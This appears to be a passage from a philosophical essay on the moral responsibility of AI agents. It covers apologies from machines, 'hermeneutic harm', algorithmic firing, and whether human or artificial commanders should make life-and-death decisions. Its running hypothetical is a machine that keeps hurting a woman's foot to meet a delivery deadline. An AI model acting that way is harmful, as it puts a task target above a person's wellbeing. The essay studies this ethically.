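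Even an honest apology from the machine would lack part of what a person's apology gives. Apologising is often hard for people, because they have to swallow their pride and face someone they have hurt. Their willingness to do it anyway shows the injured person that she matters to them. The machine has no pride. It could give up something it was aiming at, by missing a deadline to replace her shoe, and this would show how much weight it now gives her. Whether that is enough will depend on how badly it hurt her. Most people could accept such an apology for a bruised toe, but if the machine had killed someone, it is hard to imagine an apology from it that would not offend the family.

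### Making sense of the injury

People also need to work out what has happened to them. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), the philosopher Andrew Rebera argues that they do this partly by adjusting attitudes such as resentment, giving up some and keeping others as they learn more about what someone did, why he did it and what he is like. If the woman finds out that someone pushed the man on the bus, she sees that it was an accident. If she finds out that he did it on purpose, she goes on resenting him, but she at least understands what happened.

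Rebera thinks AI can disrupt this process. The woman may learn that the machine counted a late parcel as worse than several seconds of her pain, but she still has to decide whether that was contempt, a bad setting, or something she has no word for. If she treats it as a fault, she may feel that she is excusing something that knew it was hurting her. If she goes on resenting the machine, she may feel foolish for resenting an object. Rebera calls the result a hermeneutic harm, which adds to the original injury. It can occur even if a person is fully responsible for what happened, so settling whether anyone is to blame might not cure it.

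*Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) extends the idea to people who cannot make sense of, or come to terms with, unexpected, unwelcome or harmful events. According to the paper, this can happen even when the AI has no design flaw, its training data are unbiased and nobody misuses it. For example, a system might reject a prospective tenant for a sound reason that means nothing to her.

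People also struggle to make sense of illness and bad weather, but a machine that listens, explains itself and apologises may also leave them unsure whether it disregarded them, which nobody has to decide about a storm. Better responses could therefore help and hurt at the same time. An accurate account of why the machine stayed would tell the woman something she needs to know, while a moving apology could make her less sure what had hurt her. She may be better off with a plain explanation from the machine and a conversation with someone at the company who can change its settings.

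In her thesis, Semler argues that being wronged has a value that people lose when a mere behaviour harms them. Suppose an algorithm decides that a company should fire an employee, Fabiana. If the algorithm isn't a moral agent, it can't wrong her as an unfair manager could, although whoever handed the decision over to it may have wronged her. Fabiana may not care as long as she can get compensation, or may even prefer the algorithm to her manager. Semler thinks that people in Fabiana's position can waive their claim to a human decision, but that the company has no right to waive it for them.

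### Which decisions need a person?

Fabiana's algorithm doesn't understand moral reasons. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler imagines artificial agents that do. They reason about morality as competently as people and act for moral reasons, but feel nothing. Semler argues that even if moral agency doesn't require consciousness, it can still matter whether a person or one of these machines makes a moral decision. She concludes that human beings should make the decisions that call for a genuine relationship or for the parts of responsibility that people have to feel.

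She points to two differences between people and the machine that would remain even if the machine reasoned as wisely as people do. She assumes that a being without consciousness is not a moral patient, so nothing anyone did to the machine would matter for the machine's own sake. The machine would also have, at most, functional equivalents of emotions.

Semler gives two examples in her thesis. Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is ill. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the other customers' claims. Mel is owed a fair hearing from someone who can take responsibility for the result, and Semler thinks a nonconscious agent could give her one. Eleanor is a soldier, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks an artificial commander could not fully take part in its relationship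 with Eleanor, and that this would matter even if it considered everything a human commander would.

One explanation for the difference is that Eleanor may want the person who risks her life to be someone who could grieve for her. Mel has no comparable interest in the mechanic's feelings about her cat. Semler considers that the garage might be Mel's only chance to talk to anyone that day, but doesn't think this is usually enough to require a human mechanic. The machine on the woman's foot is closer to the mechanic. It has to notice her pain, give it proper weight and answer for the result, but none of this requires a relationship with her. Juries, doctors and hiring managers are harder to classify, because their decisions can change the life of someone they may never meet again.

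Semler assumes that the human and artificial commanders would decide equally well, and the argument about Eleanor is weaker if they would not. If three in a hundred soldiers died on operations ordered by a human commander, and only one in a hundred on those ordered by an artificial one, Eleanor might well prefer the artificial commander even though it would not grieve for her. It would be hard to justify refusing her for her own sake. An army could try to give her both the lower risk and a commander who would grieve for her by having the machine estimate the risks and a human make the decision. That would help only if the human commander knew Eleanor, understood the estimate and was free to reject it. If he approved whatever the machine recommended, the machine would in effect be making the decision.
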